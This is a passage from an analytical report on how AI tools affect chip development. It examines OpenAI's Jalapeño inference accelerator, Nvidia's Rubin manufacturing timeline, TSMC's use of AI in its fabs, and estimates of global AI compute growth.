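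Verkor, Architect Labs and the Tokyo researchers haven't reported measurements from a manufactured chip. An AI-designed chip does exist in silicon, though Tom's Hardware said otherwise. *Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples* describes Enlightenment-1, a manufactured RISC-V processor that runs Linux and performs about as well as an Intel 80486SX from 1991. Its design took under five hours and involved no language model. A program built the logic from examples of inputs and correct outputs, and refined it until it was fully accurate. Itoh and Kadomoto also cite ChatCPU, a 2024 system that used a language model to help design and verify a RISC-V processor that reached tape-out. Both chips are much simpler than an accelerator with HBM and fast network links.

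## OpenAI's Jalapeño: nine months from design to tape-out

Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, is an inference accelerator with HBM and fast network links, and it already exists in silicon. OpenAI developed it with Broadcom, which helps other companies turn their designs into finished chips and also makes its own network chips. OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño on June 24, 2026, and said the project went from initial design to tape-out in nine months with help from OpenAI's own models. The company believes this is the fastest development of any advanced, high-performance custom chip. The project is the strongest public evidence that AI can shorten a whole design schedule rather than one job within it, although several other advantages would also have sped up the work.

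### When the clock started

*OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, dates the tape-out to November 2025, so the nine months began around February 2025. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, OpenAI's engineers counted from the initial RTL, not from the first sketch of the chip as "initial design" suggests, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The engineers' timeline put the architecture concept in late 2024. Shan and colleagues count from the first hiring, in the middle of 2024, and get about 16 months.

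Nine months is the better figure for how long the engineers took to write, check and lay out the chip, and sixteen months for how long OpenAI took to go from having no chip team to having a finished design. The announcement's summary, "from design to production in nine months", is misleading because the nine months end at tape-out, which is when a factory can start work.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
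| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept |
| About February 2025 | Initial RTL |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| About May 2026 | First chips in the laboratory |
| June 24, 2026 | Announcement |
| August 25, 2026 | First measured results |
| End of 2026 | First deployment (planned) |
| Late 2027 | Most of the first large production volume (planned) |

Sources disagree about when the first chips reached the laboratory. ServeTheHome describes a slide that puts Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on the chip in early 2026. But Shan and colleagues, who visited the laboratory, write in late August that the team had spent only three months testing actual silicon, which points to May. May is more likely because it leaves six months for masks, wafers and packaging, whereas running Codex in February or March would have left only three or four. "Early 2026" may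 be a loose label for the first half of the year. The chips had certainly arrived by June 24, when OpenAI reported that samples were running at their target speed and power.

By late August, the factory was already making B0, the chip's second stepping. Shan and colleagues estimate that B0 delivers roughly 25 percent more performance per watt than A0, which produced all the published results. They also think tests on A0 helped the engineers improve B0's tools for tracing what the chip does. If so, OpenAI finished B0 between about May and August 2026, or 15 to 18 months after the initial RTL. OpenAI will probably use B0 for volume production, in which case the design that taped out after nine months wasn't the final one.

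As of August, OpenAI planned to begin deployment by the end of the year. Broadcom expected the first commercial use at Microsoft and other partners by then, but OpenAI said large volumes would come in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Shan and colleagues expect production to rise gradually through 2027, with most of the output at the end of that year.

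In early December 2026, The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy* reported that OpenAI was discussing installing about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips in a data center it would lease. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its Custom Jalapeno Chips*, placed the site near Austin, Texas, and said it would be the chip's first large-scale deployment. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report.

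A Jalapeño system of two racks holds 128 accelerators and draws about 160 kilowatts. At that rate, 300 megawatts would run about 240,000 accelerators, before allowing for cooling. OpenAI could meet its year-end deadline with a few racks, which would add very little to its computing capacity.

### Smaller arithmetic circuits

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says AI helped the team explore different implementations and shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and verifying. The engineers worked in rounds, without a complete specification at the start. In each round, they changed the design, simulated AI workloads on it, checked the RTL and looked at the resulting area, power and timing. Shorter rounds left time for later changes, and ServeTheHome reports that major ones went in up to the day of the RTL freeze, after which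 the code is supposed to stay fixed. The shorter rounds could have brought tape-out forward or produced a better chip by the same date. OpenAI hasn't published how long a round takes with and without AI.

OpenAI does have figures for the arithmetic circuits, where its models did much the same job as Nvidia's earlier PrefixRL. At Hot Chips, it credited AI with shrinking the matrix unit by 10 percent and the vector units, which apply one operation to many numbers at once, by 8 percent. OpenAI's November 18 post, *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, gives a saving of about 13 percent for the vector unit, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026). The figures may differ because the new one covers only the area of the standard cells, while a vector unit can also contain memory that the changes didn't affect. OpenAI says tests on the finished silicon confirmed the improvements.

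One redesigned multiplier took up about 15 percent less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. A two-cycle circuit has to store intermediate values between cycles, so finishing in one cycle removes that storage. But the whole multiplication then has to fit into that cycle, which lasts about 0.6 nanoseconds at the first chips' speed of 1.7 GHz. The models also made an adder about 15 percent smaller, though it still takes two cycles.

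These changes affect far more of the chip than PrefixRL's adders did. If the matrix and vector units took up a third of Jalapeño's main die, for example, making them 10 percent smaller would free about 3 percent of the die. OpenAI says it used the savings to fit more computing power into the chip without missing its schedule.

OpenAI began this work in early 2025 with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. By OpenAI's account, earlier models helped with the design and bring-up, and the latest ones help to program the chip. This is more plausible than Shan and colleagues' statement that models like GPT-5.6 Sol have helped design it, because that model is too recent to have worked on a design that taped out in November 2025. In early 2025, language models were still poor at much hardware work, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's CVDP scores show, so AI probably did not design or verify most of Jalapeño by itself. Later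 models could presumably contribute more.

### XLS, a language closer to software

OpenAI's engineers also used XLS, an open-source hardware language and toolset from Google. In Verilog, a designer usually decides what the circuit does in each clock cycle and which flip-flops hold the values between cycles. In XLS, the designer writes the calculation much like an ordinary program and specifies a clock speed or a number of cycles. The compiler then divides the calculation among the cycles, adds the flip-flops and produces the Verilog.

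To test whether a two-cycle multiplier could work in one cycle, an engineer using Verilog usually has to rewrite part of the code. In XLS, the engineer can change a setting, recompile the circuit and see whether it still meets its time limit.

XLS also suits language models, which are trained on much more software than hardware code. With XLS, they are less likely to make the kinds of timing mistakes they made with VerCore and in the CVDP tests, because the compiler handles most of the timing. A model can also run XLS code as a normal program, test a new circuit on many inputs within seconds, and run the slower RTL simulation only on versions that pass. But XLS helps human engineers in the same ways, so some of the time it saved would have been saved without AI.

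### Software for a new chip

Developers have been writing code for CUDA, the programming platform for Nvidia's GPUs, since 2007, while Jalapeño started with almost no software. Even if the first chips work perfectly, they can't run a language model well without fast kernels written for them. Writing kernels is therefore part of bring-up, and slow progress can delay a chip's productive use by months.

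OpenAI designed Jalapeño with AI programmers in mind. The chip has 64 slices of processor cores, each paired with its own slice of HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) explains that this pairing makes memory delays predictable. The programmer decides where to put the data and when the cores exchange it. Finding the best arrangement by hand would be tedious, but an AI system can try many and measure each one.

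Some kernels run to about 3,000 lines, according to Shan and colleagues, and OpenAI tests them with automatic correctness checks. People were closely involved in the early kernel work, but a scaled-up internal version of Codex later did more of it. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as expert-written ones. These parts handle attention, which relates each word to earlier ones, and the "mixture of experts", which uses only some of the network for each word. The speedup for the whole model is smaller. If the improved parts had taken up half the running time, speeding them up 1.6 times would make the model about 1.23 times as fast.

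The team also used Codex with the GPT-Astra model to get three open models running at high performance within two months, although they weren't in Jalapeño's original production plan. One of them, DeepSeek R1, uses an unusual form of attention for which OpenAI had no kernels, so Codex wrote the kernels without help from the company's kernel engineers. Throughput then more than doubled at some settings in under two weeks.

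OpenAI has a simulator called chilisim that predicts the chip's measured performance to within 5 percent. A simulator like this lets people and agents try out kernels before the first chips come back from the factory. Shan and colleagues think Jalapeño's software has matured faster than that of Nvidia's Rubin, which taped out a month earlier. They mostly credit close cooperation between OpenAI's hardware and software teams.

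AI may therefore have saved more time after tape-out than before it. The models were much better by then, and kernels are easy to test on real chips. The nine-month figure excludes any time saved after tape-out.

### Other reasons for the speed

OpenAI attributes the short schedule to joint work on hardware and software, Broadcom's expertise in silicon, and the use of OpenAI's models "to accelerate parts of the design and optimization process". It doesn't say how much each contributed.

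Broadcom handled the chip's physical implementation and supplied the networking and connectivity technology. Fast links depend on analog circuits, which Yoshioka's agents struggled with, but Broadcom has experienced engineers and proven circuits from earlier products. OpenAI therefore didn't have to develop these circuits from scratch, and the nine months don't include the years Broadcom had already worked on them. Celestica, a contract manufacturer, worked on the boards and racks, so OpenAI's engineers could concentrate on the accelerator.

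OpenAI also hired people with chip-design experience. Richard Ho, its head of hardware, worked on several generations of Google's TPU and on Anton, a line of specialized supercomputers. According to Optica's *Richard Ho*, he also co-founded a company that made chip-verification tools. That experience is useful on a project whose schedule could easily have depended on verification.

Jalapeño was simpler to design than a new Nvidia GPU. It doesn't have to run old software or train models, and it has one large compute die, while Blackwell and Rubin each have two. Its many similar core slices let engineers reuse their work. Jalapeño also runs other developers' models well, so Shan and colleagues reject the common description of it as a chip only for OpenAI's models. But a general inference chip still handles fewer kinds of work than a GPU.

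Shan and colleagues also say OpenAI spent a lot of money, which can buy more engineers, more emulators and faster service from suppliers. But money isn't enough by itself. Meta and Microsoft have worked on their own AI chips for much longer, and Shan and colleagues regard those programs as failing to get off the ground.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has given the most useful indication of how much AI contributed. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* quotes him as saying that the models took weeks off the production schedule. He doesn't think they found any optimization that human designers couldn't have found. Experts looking at the results would say "this was on my list", but it was one of 20 things that would have taken them another month to reach.

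If AI saved six weeks, for example, OpenAI would have needed about ten and a half months without it, which would still have been very fast. Brockman was talking mainly about circuit optimization, so his estimate may leave out time saved in verification or elsewhere. But OpenAI sells AI models and has an incentive to play up their contribution, which makes his modest estimate more believable.

Comparisons with other companies' schedules don't establish how AI affected Jalapeño's. Roach (2026) says in *‘This is how AI should be used’* that OpenAI cut typical development time in half. Nine months is half of 18, the low end of Verkor's range of 18 to 36 months for leading-edge chips. But companies start counting at different points. If the 18 months include choosing an architecture and assembling a team, the fairer figure for Jalapeño is 16 months, a difference of only two months. No company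 has developed a comparable chip with the same people, partners and budget but without AI.

OpenAI's work with AMD helps to separate AI's contribution from some of these other advantages. OpenAI's models rewrote the RTL of important blocks in AMD's flagship GPU, which AMD's engineers had already optimized heavily. The combined measure of power, performance and area improved by up to 14 percent. The project took less than five months, and 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI estimated it would normally have taken about a year. AMD included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture.

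The models were improving an existing AMD product, so neither Broadcom nor a clean-sheet architecture can explain these gains. The gains are good evidence that AI speeds up circuit optimization by a factor of two or more. They don't show that AMD will finish a GPU seven months sooner, since the optimization may not have been on its critical path. Jalapeño's second generation, which was "deep in development" in August, may be a better test of the schedule, but its engineers can reuse RTL and software from the first, so a shorter project won't be due to better AI alone.

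### Performance

A quick design would mean less if the chip were poor, as first chips often are. OpenAI tested Jalapeño on InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis, against Nvidia's Blackwell systems:

| Model | Nvidia system | Peak throughput per kilowatt | Time to complete a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 times as high | 1.03 s instead of 1.80 s |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 times as high | 1.65 s instead of 5.99 s |
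| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 times as high | 1.56 s instead of 5.31 s |

OpenAI also reports leads of 50 to 100 times, but only at the Nvidia system's fastest response speed, where that system serves very few users at once.

Jalapeño didn't use speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several words ahead and the large model checks them together. When the Nvidia system used it for DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño's lead in throughput per kilowatt fell from 1.7 to 1.5 times. Jalapeño should gain more once it has the technique too.

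Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's lab, but OpenAI supplied the numbers. The tests used single requests with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. They didn't include long conversations or agent workloads, which put more strain on memory and networking. The models tested were also smaller or older than the leading open models.

The comparison with Blackwell also favors Jalapeño, which uses newer memory and will compete with Rubin. Against the best Rubin results published by July, Jalapeño produced more output per megawatt, again without speculative decoding, and about as much per dollar. Both systems' software was still immature. On this evidence, OpenAI's first chip is competitive with the best available, which is impressive, though its exact position is uncertain.

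### Cheaper inference, not training

Jalapeño runs models but doesn't train them. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that OpenAI therefore remains highly dependent on Nvidia and other suppliers. The chip performs best with 4-bit numbers, which Tom's Hardware says may not be precise enough for training. With 8-bit numbers, its peak speed is about a third of Blackwell Ultra's.

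Jalapeño can contribute to the hardware feedback loop only by making inference cheaper. Every GPU no longer needed to serve ChatGPT users can be used for training. Reinforcement learning also needs a lot of inference, because a model has to produce many attempts at a task before the training program can reward the good ones. AI agents that do research, write kernels or look for better circuits also run on inference.

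HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, has said early samples cut inference costs by about half compared with a typical AI GPU. Part of that saving comes from Broadcom's profit margin being lower than Nvidia's, rather than from a better design. The article also reports that the most active Codex users inside OpenAI run more than 60 hours of agent work in a single day. At half the cost, the same budget would pay for twice as much. But OpenAI won't have most of its first large batch of chips until late 2027, almost three years after its engineers began writing the RTL.

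## Nvidia's Rubin after tape-out

Jalapeño doesn't train models, so Nvidia's Rubin is a better example of how long a new training chip takes to arrive once its design is finished. Rubin is the GPU generation after Blackwell. Nvidia sells it with its Vera CPU, mainly in the 72-GPU Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. Nvidia expects Rubin to train mixture-of-experts models with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell, according to NVIDIA's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), so AI developers lose a lot of computing power for every month they wait.

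### Rubin's schedule

Shan and colleagues say Nvidia completed the tape-out of Rubin's CoWoS design, meaning the whole package rather than just the processor dies, in October 2025. On August 25, 2026, they wrote that Vera Rubin systems were starting to ship. Nvidia confirmed the second date a day later. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said production shipments had begun earlier that month. (Nvidia's fiscal years end in January, so its fiscal 2027 is mostly calendar 2026.)

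That makes ten months, but the processor dies must have taped out before October. On August 27, 2025, Kress said in NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the Rubin platform's chips were already "in fab". By November 19, the company had received silicon and begun bring-up, according to NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). The seven weeks between the start of October and that date are too short to make an advanced processor from scratch. The dies had probably taped out by July 2025, which would make the full wait a little over a year.

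| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| By August 27, 2025 | Chips in the factory |
| October 2025 | Tape-out of the complete package |
| By November 19, 2025 | First silicon in Nvidia's laboratories |
| Late February 2026 | First samples to customers |
| August 2026 | First production shipments |
| August to October 2026 | First quarter of sales, about $20 billion |

Shilov (2026) reports the sales figure in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia estimates that each gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems brings it about $40 billion in revenue, so the first quarter's sales correspond to roughly half a gigawatt. Customers had already deployed nearly nine gigawatts of Blackwell systems by February. Even after a fast start, a new generation takes a while to make up much of the world's AI computing.

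Announcements of "full production" don't reliably indicate when customers can get a chip. TechInsights' *Vera Rubin Power Budget* (2026) described the platform as in mass production in January. At the GTC Taipei conference, around the start of June, NVIDIA announced that Vera Rubin was ramping into full production, but said in the same release that production shipments would begin in the fall. The announcements may still be accurate, because a factory can work on a chip for months before the first rack is ready.

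Sources disagree on whether Rubin was late. TrendForce's *HBM4 Mass Production Delayed to End of 1Q26 By Spec Upgrades* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2025 Nvidia raised the speed it required of HBM4, the memory in Rubin, to more than 11 gigabits per second per pin. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron had to change their designs and submit new samples. Blackwell was also selling so well that Nvidia ordered more memory for it and revised Rubin's production schedule. In April, TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delay Risks Amid Ongoing Supply Chain Adjustments* (2026) also cited a new network chip, higher power use and more demanding liquid cooling as problems. The firm cut its forecast for Rubin's share of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments in 2026 from 29 to 22 percent.

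An Nvidia spokesperson denied the memory delay in Tom's Hardware's *HBM4 mass production delayed as Nvidia pushes memory specs higher*, saying suppliers were on track to ship in the second half of 2026 as planned. Both accounts could be right, because Nvidia had promised only that Rubin would ramp in the second half of the year. It could have fallen a few months behind an internal plan and still met its public target. In May, Kress narrowed the start of production shipments to the third quarter, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026), and Nvidia met that target too.

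The faster memory may not have been worth the effort. In August, Shan and colleagues gave the speed of Rubin's HBM4 as 9.6 gigabits per second per pin, well below what Nvidia had reportedly requested.

Blackwell made up for most of the missing Rubin chips. TrendForce lowered its forecast for growth in Nvidia's total high-end shipments only slightly, from 26.8 percent to about 26 percent. If TrendForce is right, AI developers got nearly as many chips as previously forecast, but more of them were older. A company that can sell every current-generation chip it makes also has less reason to hurry with the next generation, however quickly its engineers finish the design.

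### Where the months go

A new chip design usually goes through the factory at least twice, first to make chips for testing and later to make chips to sell.

| Stage | Approximate time | What mostly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating one mask | Two weeks on ordinary processors | Computing |
| Processing wafers | 14 to 20 weeks | Physics, chemistry and queues |
| Packaging and testing | Up to 6 weeks | Physics, queues and caution |
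| Bring-up before customer samples | At least 3 months for Rubin | Caution and debugging |
| HBM4 redesign and qualification | 6 to 9 months for Rubin, alongside other work | Caution and a late change |

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, gave the mask figure in 2023. The estimates for wafers and for packaging and testing come from the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, which published them in 2021 for advanced chips in general. The last two rows follow from the dates Nvidia and TrendForce gave for Rubin.

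To make masks, a manufacturer first calculates the pattern for each layer. An electron beam then draws the pattern on a plate, and technicians inspect it and repair defects. Nvidia's H100 needed 89 masks, but they take less than 89 times two weeks because a manufacturer can calculate many at once. The factory needs only the first few masks to start work, and the masks for the upper layers can be finished while it processes the wafers.

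Wafer processing takes the longest, at 14 to 20 weeks. For a chip with 89 masks, that is 1.1 to 1.6 days per mask. Part of this is due to physics and chemistry, because films take time to grow and many steps need the result of the one before.

Queues take up much of the rest. A wafer visits the same kinds of machines repeatedly, and in a busy factory it often spends more time waiting for them than being processed. Manufacturers can save weeks by moving a customer's first test wafers to the front of the line, but they can't do this for a whole production run, because putting one wafer first makes another wait.

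Each Rubin package contains two compute dies and eight stacks of memory, and a single bad part can ruin the whole expensive package. The manufacturer therefore tests the dies before joining them and tests the package afterward. Skipping these tests would save time at first, but faulty racks would reach customers and the savings would be lost.

The first masks take two weeks, wafers take 14 to 20 weeks, and packaging and testing take 6 weeks. The total is 22 to 28 weeks, or about five to six and a half months. Jalapeño's first chips took about six months. Two consecutive runs would take 10 to 13 months, close to the full time from Rubin's tape-out to its production shipments.

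Nvidia seems to have partly overlapped the two runs. If TechInsights was right that mass production began in January, it started before customers received their first samples. January to August is about seven months, enough for one production run and rack assembly. On the August 2025 call, Cantor Fitzgerald analyst CJ Muse mentioned a longer lead time of 12 months from "wafer in to rack out", which Huang neither confirmed nor corrected. Muse's figure probably includes waits for scarce parts and factory capacity.

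When to start production depends mainly on how cautious Nvidia is. Starting before bring-up is complete saves months, but a serious bug could make thousands of wafers worthless. If AI improved verification enough to make engineers confident that the first stepping was good enough to sell, Nvidia could start volume production earlier. It might even skip the separate test run, though few companies would take that risk with a chip this expensive.

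A new stepping can take a few weeks or several months, depending on which layers change. Factories often hold some wafers back after making the transistors, so that engineers can correct the wiring above them without starting over. Fixing an error in the transistors requires a full run. In 2024, Nvidia changed a mask for Blackwell because too few of the chips worked. The company hasn't said how many steppings Rubin needed.

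HBM4 qualification ran alongside most of this work, so it delays the product only if the memory is ready last. TrendForce describes such a delay, and Nvidia denies it. Much of the qualification time came from Nvidia asking for more speed after the suppliers had designed their parts. Faster chip design could make such late changes more common, because GPU architects could revise their plans more quickly than memory makers could follow.

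How quickly factories can assemble racks depends heavily on how familiar the design is. Blackwell Ultra, an improved Blackwell, used the same rack as the original, and the factories switched to it in late July and early August 2025. By August 27, they were back at full speed, producing about 1,000 racks a week. Nvidia kept Rubin's rack compatible with the Blackwell system for the same reason and redesigned its trays to work without cables. Preparing the buildings takes even longer. Huang said in August that customers often have to secure land, power and a building two or three years ahead, so they start before the chip they will install has taped out.

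### From two years to one

Nvidia says it now releases a new AI platform every year, compared with roughly every two years before. This looks like the kind of acceleration one might expect from AI design tools. But most of it comes from counting upgrades as well as new architectures:

| Generation | First production shipments | Months since the last new architecture |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (Ampere) | May 2020 | |
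| H100 (Hopper) | About September 2022 | About 28 |
| H200 (Hopper upgrade) | 2024 | |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | About December 2024 | About 27 |
| GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | May to July 2025 | |
| Vera Rubin | August 2026 | About 20 |
| Rubin Ultra | 2027 (planned) | |
| Feynman | 2028 (planned) | 17 to 28 |

Some of these dates are approximate. Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026) of the GTC keynote says only that Ampere shipped "some six years ago", which fits its launch in May 2020. Nvidia described August to October 2025 as Hopper's 13th quarter, so the first was August to October 2022. Blackwell's date is the least certain. Nvidia reported its first large sales for the quarter that ended in January 2025, but in February 2026 Kress said that the Blackwell NVL72 rack had been released nearly a year earlier. Counting from March 2025 would make Blackwell's interval 30 months and Rubin's only 17.

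The time from Hopper to Rubin doesn't depend on that choice. Nvidia took about 47 months to deliver two new architectures, or 23.5 months each, compared with 28 months from Ampere to Hopper. That is faster, but far from twice as fast. In the same period, Nvidia delivered four successors to the H100, almost exactly one a year: the H200, Blackwell, Blackwell Ultra and Rubin.

The upgrades are useful products but take much less design work. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. The GB300 shares the GB200's architecture, software and physical footprint, which is why the factories could switch so quickly. Burt reports that the Feynman platform, with the new Rosa CPU, is due in 2028. If it ships in August of that year, the gap after Rubin will be 24 months, which is about the same pace as before. In November 2026, NVIDIA said its roadmap was on track.

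Parallel teams also make the interval between generations shorter than the time needed to develop a chip. If a GPU takes four years from first idea to delivery and a new team starts every two years, a new GPU comes out every two years. If a team starts every year, a new GPU comes out every year, though each still takes four years to develop. The shorter interval requires more engineers. At Dally's figure of 3,000 person-years for a new GPU, one design every two years needs an average of 1,500 people, and one every year needs 3,000.

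Nvidia can afford this. In February 2026, Kress put its research and development budget at nearly $20 billion a year, compared with a little over $7 billion in fiscal 2023. The money also has to cover more kinds of chip, because the Rubin platform launched with six, including the CPU and several network chips. Huang said in 2025 that Nvidia had worked on the Blackwell rack for several years before its release, so launching products yearly didn't mean developing each one in a year.

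It's hard to credit AI tools with much of the change. Nvidia's public roadmap already showed yearly releases in late 2023, when ChipNeMo was a new research project and the best language models were poor at hardware work. NVCell was in use earlier and may have helped, but it doesn't explain the upgrades, most of which needed no new cell library. GPT-5.3-Codex, which Huang said in February 2026 was in wide use at Nvidia, came out months after Rubin's processor had gone to the factory. It could have helped with Rubin's software, but not with the original design.

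Nvidia says that AI makes its engineers more productive. In August, Kress said AI tools had already improved productivity, though she gave no figure, and named greater use of them as one reason operating expenses would grow by more than 50 percent in fiscal 2027. Release dates alone can't rule out that AI may have kept schedules from getting longer as the chips became more complicated. A shorter interval between new architectures, without a matching rise in the number of engineers, would be better evidence of AI's effect.

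The schedule also limits how soon models trained on Rubin can help design its successors. If Rubin Ultra ships in the second half of 2027 and takes as long to ship after tape-out as Rubin did, its processor has to tape out around the middle or second half of 2026. Rubin only began shipping in August 2026, so models trained on it will come too late for most of Rubin Ultra's design. They could help with the later part of Feynman's design, but only a later generation could use them from the start.

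### AI inside the factory

AI and faster computing can also help after tape-out, at least in stages that depend on calculation, scheduling or judgment. The best-known example is cuLitho, Nvidia's software library for calculating masks on GPUs.

The calculation is necessary because the features on a modern chip are so small that light blurs them. A mask with a perfect rectangle would print a line with rounded ends, and neighboring shapes would distort one another. Engineers therefore distort the shapes on the mask so that the blurred result matches the intended pattern. To find the right distortions for billions of shapes, a computer simulates how the light will fall, compares the result with the intended pattern, adjusts the mask and tries again.

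Nvidia introduced cuLitho in March 2023 with TSMC, the lithography equipment maker ASML and Synopsys. Huang said it would cut the calculation for one mask from two weeks to eight hours. Most of the gain comes from running conventional physics calculations on GPUs, not from AI. In 2024, Nvidia added a generative AI model that generates a nearly correct mask for the conventional software to refine, and said this doubled the speed. TSMC began using cuLitho in production that year.

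TSMC's reported gain is much smaller than the one in Huang's example. The June 2026 announcement, reprinted by Design & Reuse as *NVIDIA and TSMC Bring AI Into Fabs to Advance Semiconductor Design*, reports a 20 to 50 percent improvement in "cost effectiveness or cycle time" over ordinary processors at the same cost of ownership. If that means 20 to 50 percent less time, a two-week calculation would take 7 to 11 days instead of the one night in Huang's example.

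The two claims aren't directly comparable. GPUs are expensive, and TSMC could also have shortened the old calculation by buying more ordinary processors, so a comparison at equal cost is a fairer measure of what the new software adds. In August, NVIDIA put Samsung's performance gain at "up to 20x" and didn't mention cost.

Mask calculation is on the critical path, because the factory can't begin without the first masks. Cutting the calculation from two weeks to one night would bring a new chip forward by nearly two weeks, or about 4 percent of the year between Rubin's tape-out and its production shipments. TSMC's figure implies a saving of three to seven days. If a stepping needed new masks, faster calculation would save a similar amount again. Once the masks exist, cuLitho doesn't speed up volume production, though better-calculated masks can print more accurately and so raise the yield,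 the share of chips that work.

According to the 2026 announcement, TSMC also uses Nvidia's cuEST library to simulate the chemistry of new semiconductor materials, on average 50 times faster than before. This helps develop future process nodes, but it happens too early to affect the schedule of a chip designed for an existing node. Even for a new node, a simulation can only suggest which materials to try. Engineers still have to process real wafers to test them, and each attempt can take weeks or months.

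TSMC also uses machine learning for process control. Its factories record hundreds of thousands of parameters over thousands of manufacturing steps. Software reduces these to a smaller set of inputs for models that help keep each step consistent, and process variation has fallen significantly, according to the announcement. Less variation mainly raises yield. It could also save some time during the first months of production, when engineers are working out why chips fail, but each wafer still has to go through the same steps.

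TSMC also trains vision models to find and classify defects only nanometers across, with less relabeling when the process or the inspection machines change. If engineers find a faulty machine after one day instead of one week, they lose fewer wafers. The benefit is again mostly higher yield, but earlier detection can also prevent a delay when the damaged wafers include a customer's first test chips.

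Scheduling is the most promising of these uses for shortening the critical path. TSMC runs calculations on Nvidia H200 GPUs to decide which wafers should go to which machines and when. Physics doesn't fix the waiting time between steps, so a better schedule can shorten it. If a wafer takes 16 weeks and spends half of that time waiting, cutting the wait by 10 percent would save about five and a half days. That is as much as many estimates of the time cuLitho saves at TSMC, and the saving would apply to every run, not only when a chip is new. TSMC could instead keep the queues as they are and get more wafers out of the same machines. The announcement reports "notable improvements" in productivity but gives no figures, so it isn't clear how much time, if any, customers have gained.

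Nvidia's software also helps TSMC build a FabTwin, a digital model of a factory. Engineers could use it to plan equipment and test changes before making them, which matters more for adding capacity than for finishing a particular chip.

Higher yield increases the number of racks Nvidia can ship, but it doesn't get the first one to a customer much sooner. If the share of working dies rose from 60 to 66 percent, for example, the same wafers would provide 10 percent more working dies without new lithography machines. Nvidia could sell those extra dies only if it had enough memory and packaging capacity to turn them into GPUs.

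## How many AI chips could be made in 2026

Better accelerators do little for AI progress until developers have them in large numbers. The number developers can get in a year depends on the supply of wafers, lithography machines, packaging, memory and electricity. Better chip design helps the industry get more out of some of these supplies but not others.

### Growth in computing power and in useful work

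In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This computing power grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia was ramping up the H100. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia hadn't yet recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July.

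Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, based on each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic. A Google TPU v7 counts as about 2.3. Total computing power therefore rises when factories make more chips or the chips become more powerful. According to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, or roughly 800,000, but their combined computing power doubled, so the average TPU must have become about 21 percent more powerful in three months.

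Computing power alone understates how fast useful capacity is growing. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) covers all the AI chips sold to date. It finds that their capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while their 8-bit computing power rose only 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold figure uses an index from *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, which accounts for a chip's memory and its connections to other chips as well as its computing power.

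A language model processes a whole request at once, which mostly takes arithmetic. Memory matters more when the model writes its answer, because it writes one token at a time, and for every token the chips have to fetch the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from HBM. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, 2026) calculates the fetch time for Kimi K2.6, a large open model with about 500 gigabytes of weights. A 72-GPU Blackwell rack can read 576 terabytes per second, so each fetch takes about 0.87 milliseconds.

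Suppose 100 users each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back. Moving the data takes about 918 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 150. The two can overlap, so the whole job takes about 918 milliseconds. Doubling the memory speed would halve that time, but doubling the arithmetic speed would not change it. Arithmetic becomes the limit only above about 870 users per rack. In real systems the threshold is probably higher, because they get closer to their peak arithmetic speed than to their peak memory speed.

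Designers can therefore raise useful capacity faster than arithmetic speed by giving chips faster memory and better links. But once memory is fast enough, arithmetic becomes the limit again, and Epoch AI expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow. In May, it estimated that the world's memory bandwidth for AI was growing 4.1-fold a year and its computing power 3.4-fold, and said the slower of the two would limit long-run growth. The 3.4-fold estimate is higher than the autumn figures, probably because it covers an earlier period that includes the surge of 2023.

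Epoch AI puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. If that total grows 2.6-fold in 2026, companies will sell another 32 million. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the average for Google's third-quarter TPUs, that would be very roughly 13 million accelerators. The number would be lower if a large share were Rubin chips, which are much more powerful.

### Wafers and lithography machines

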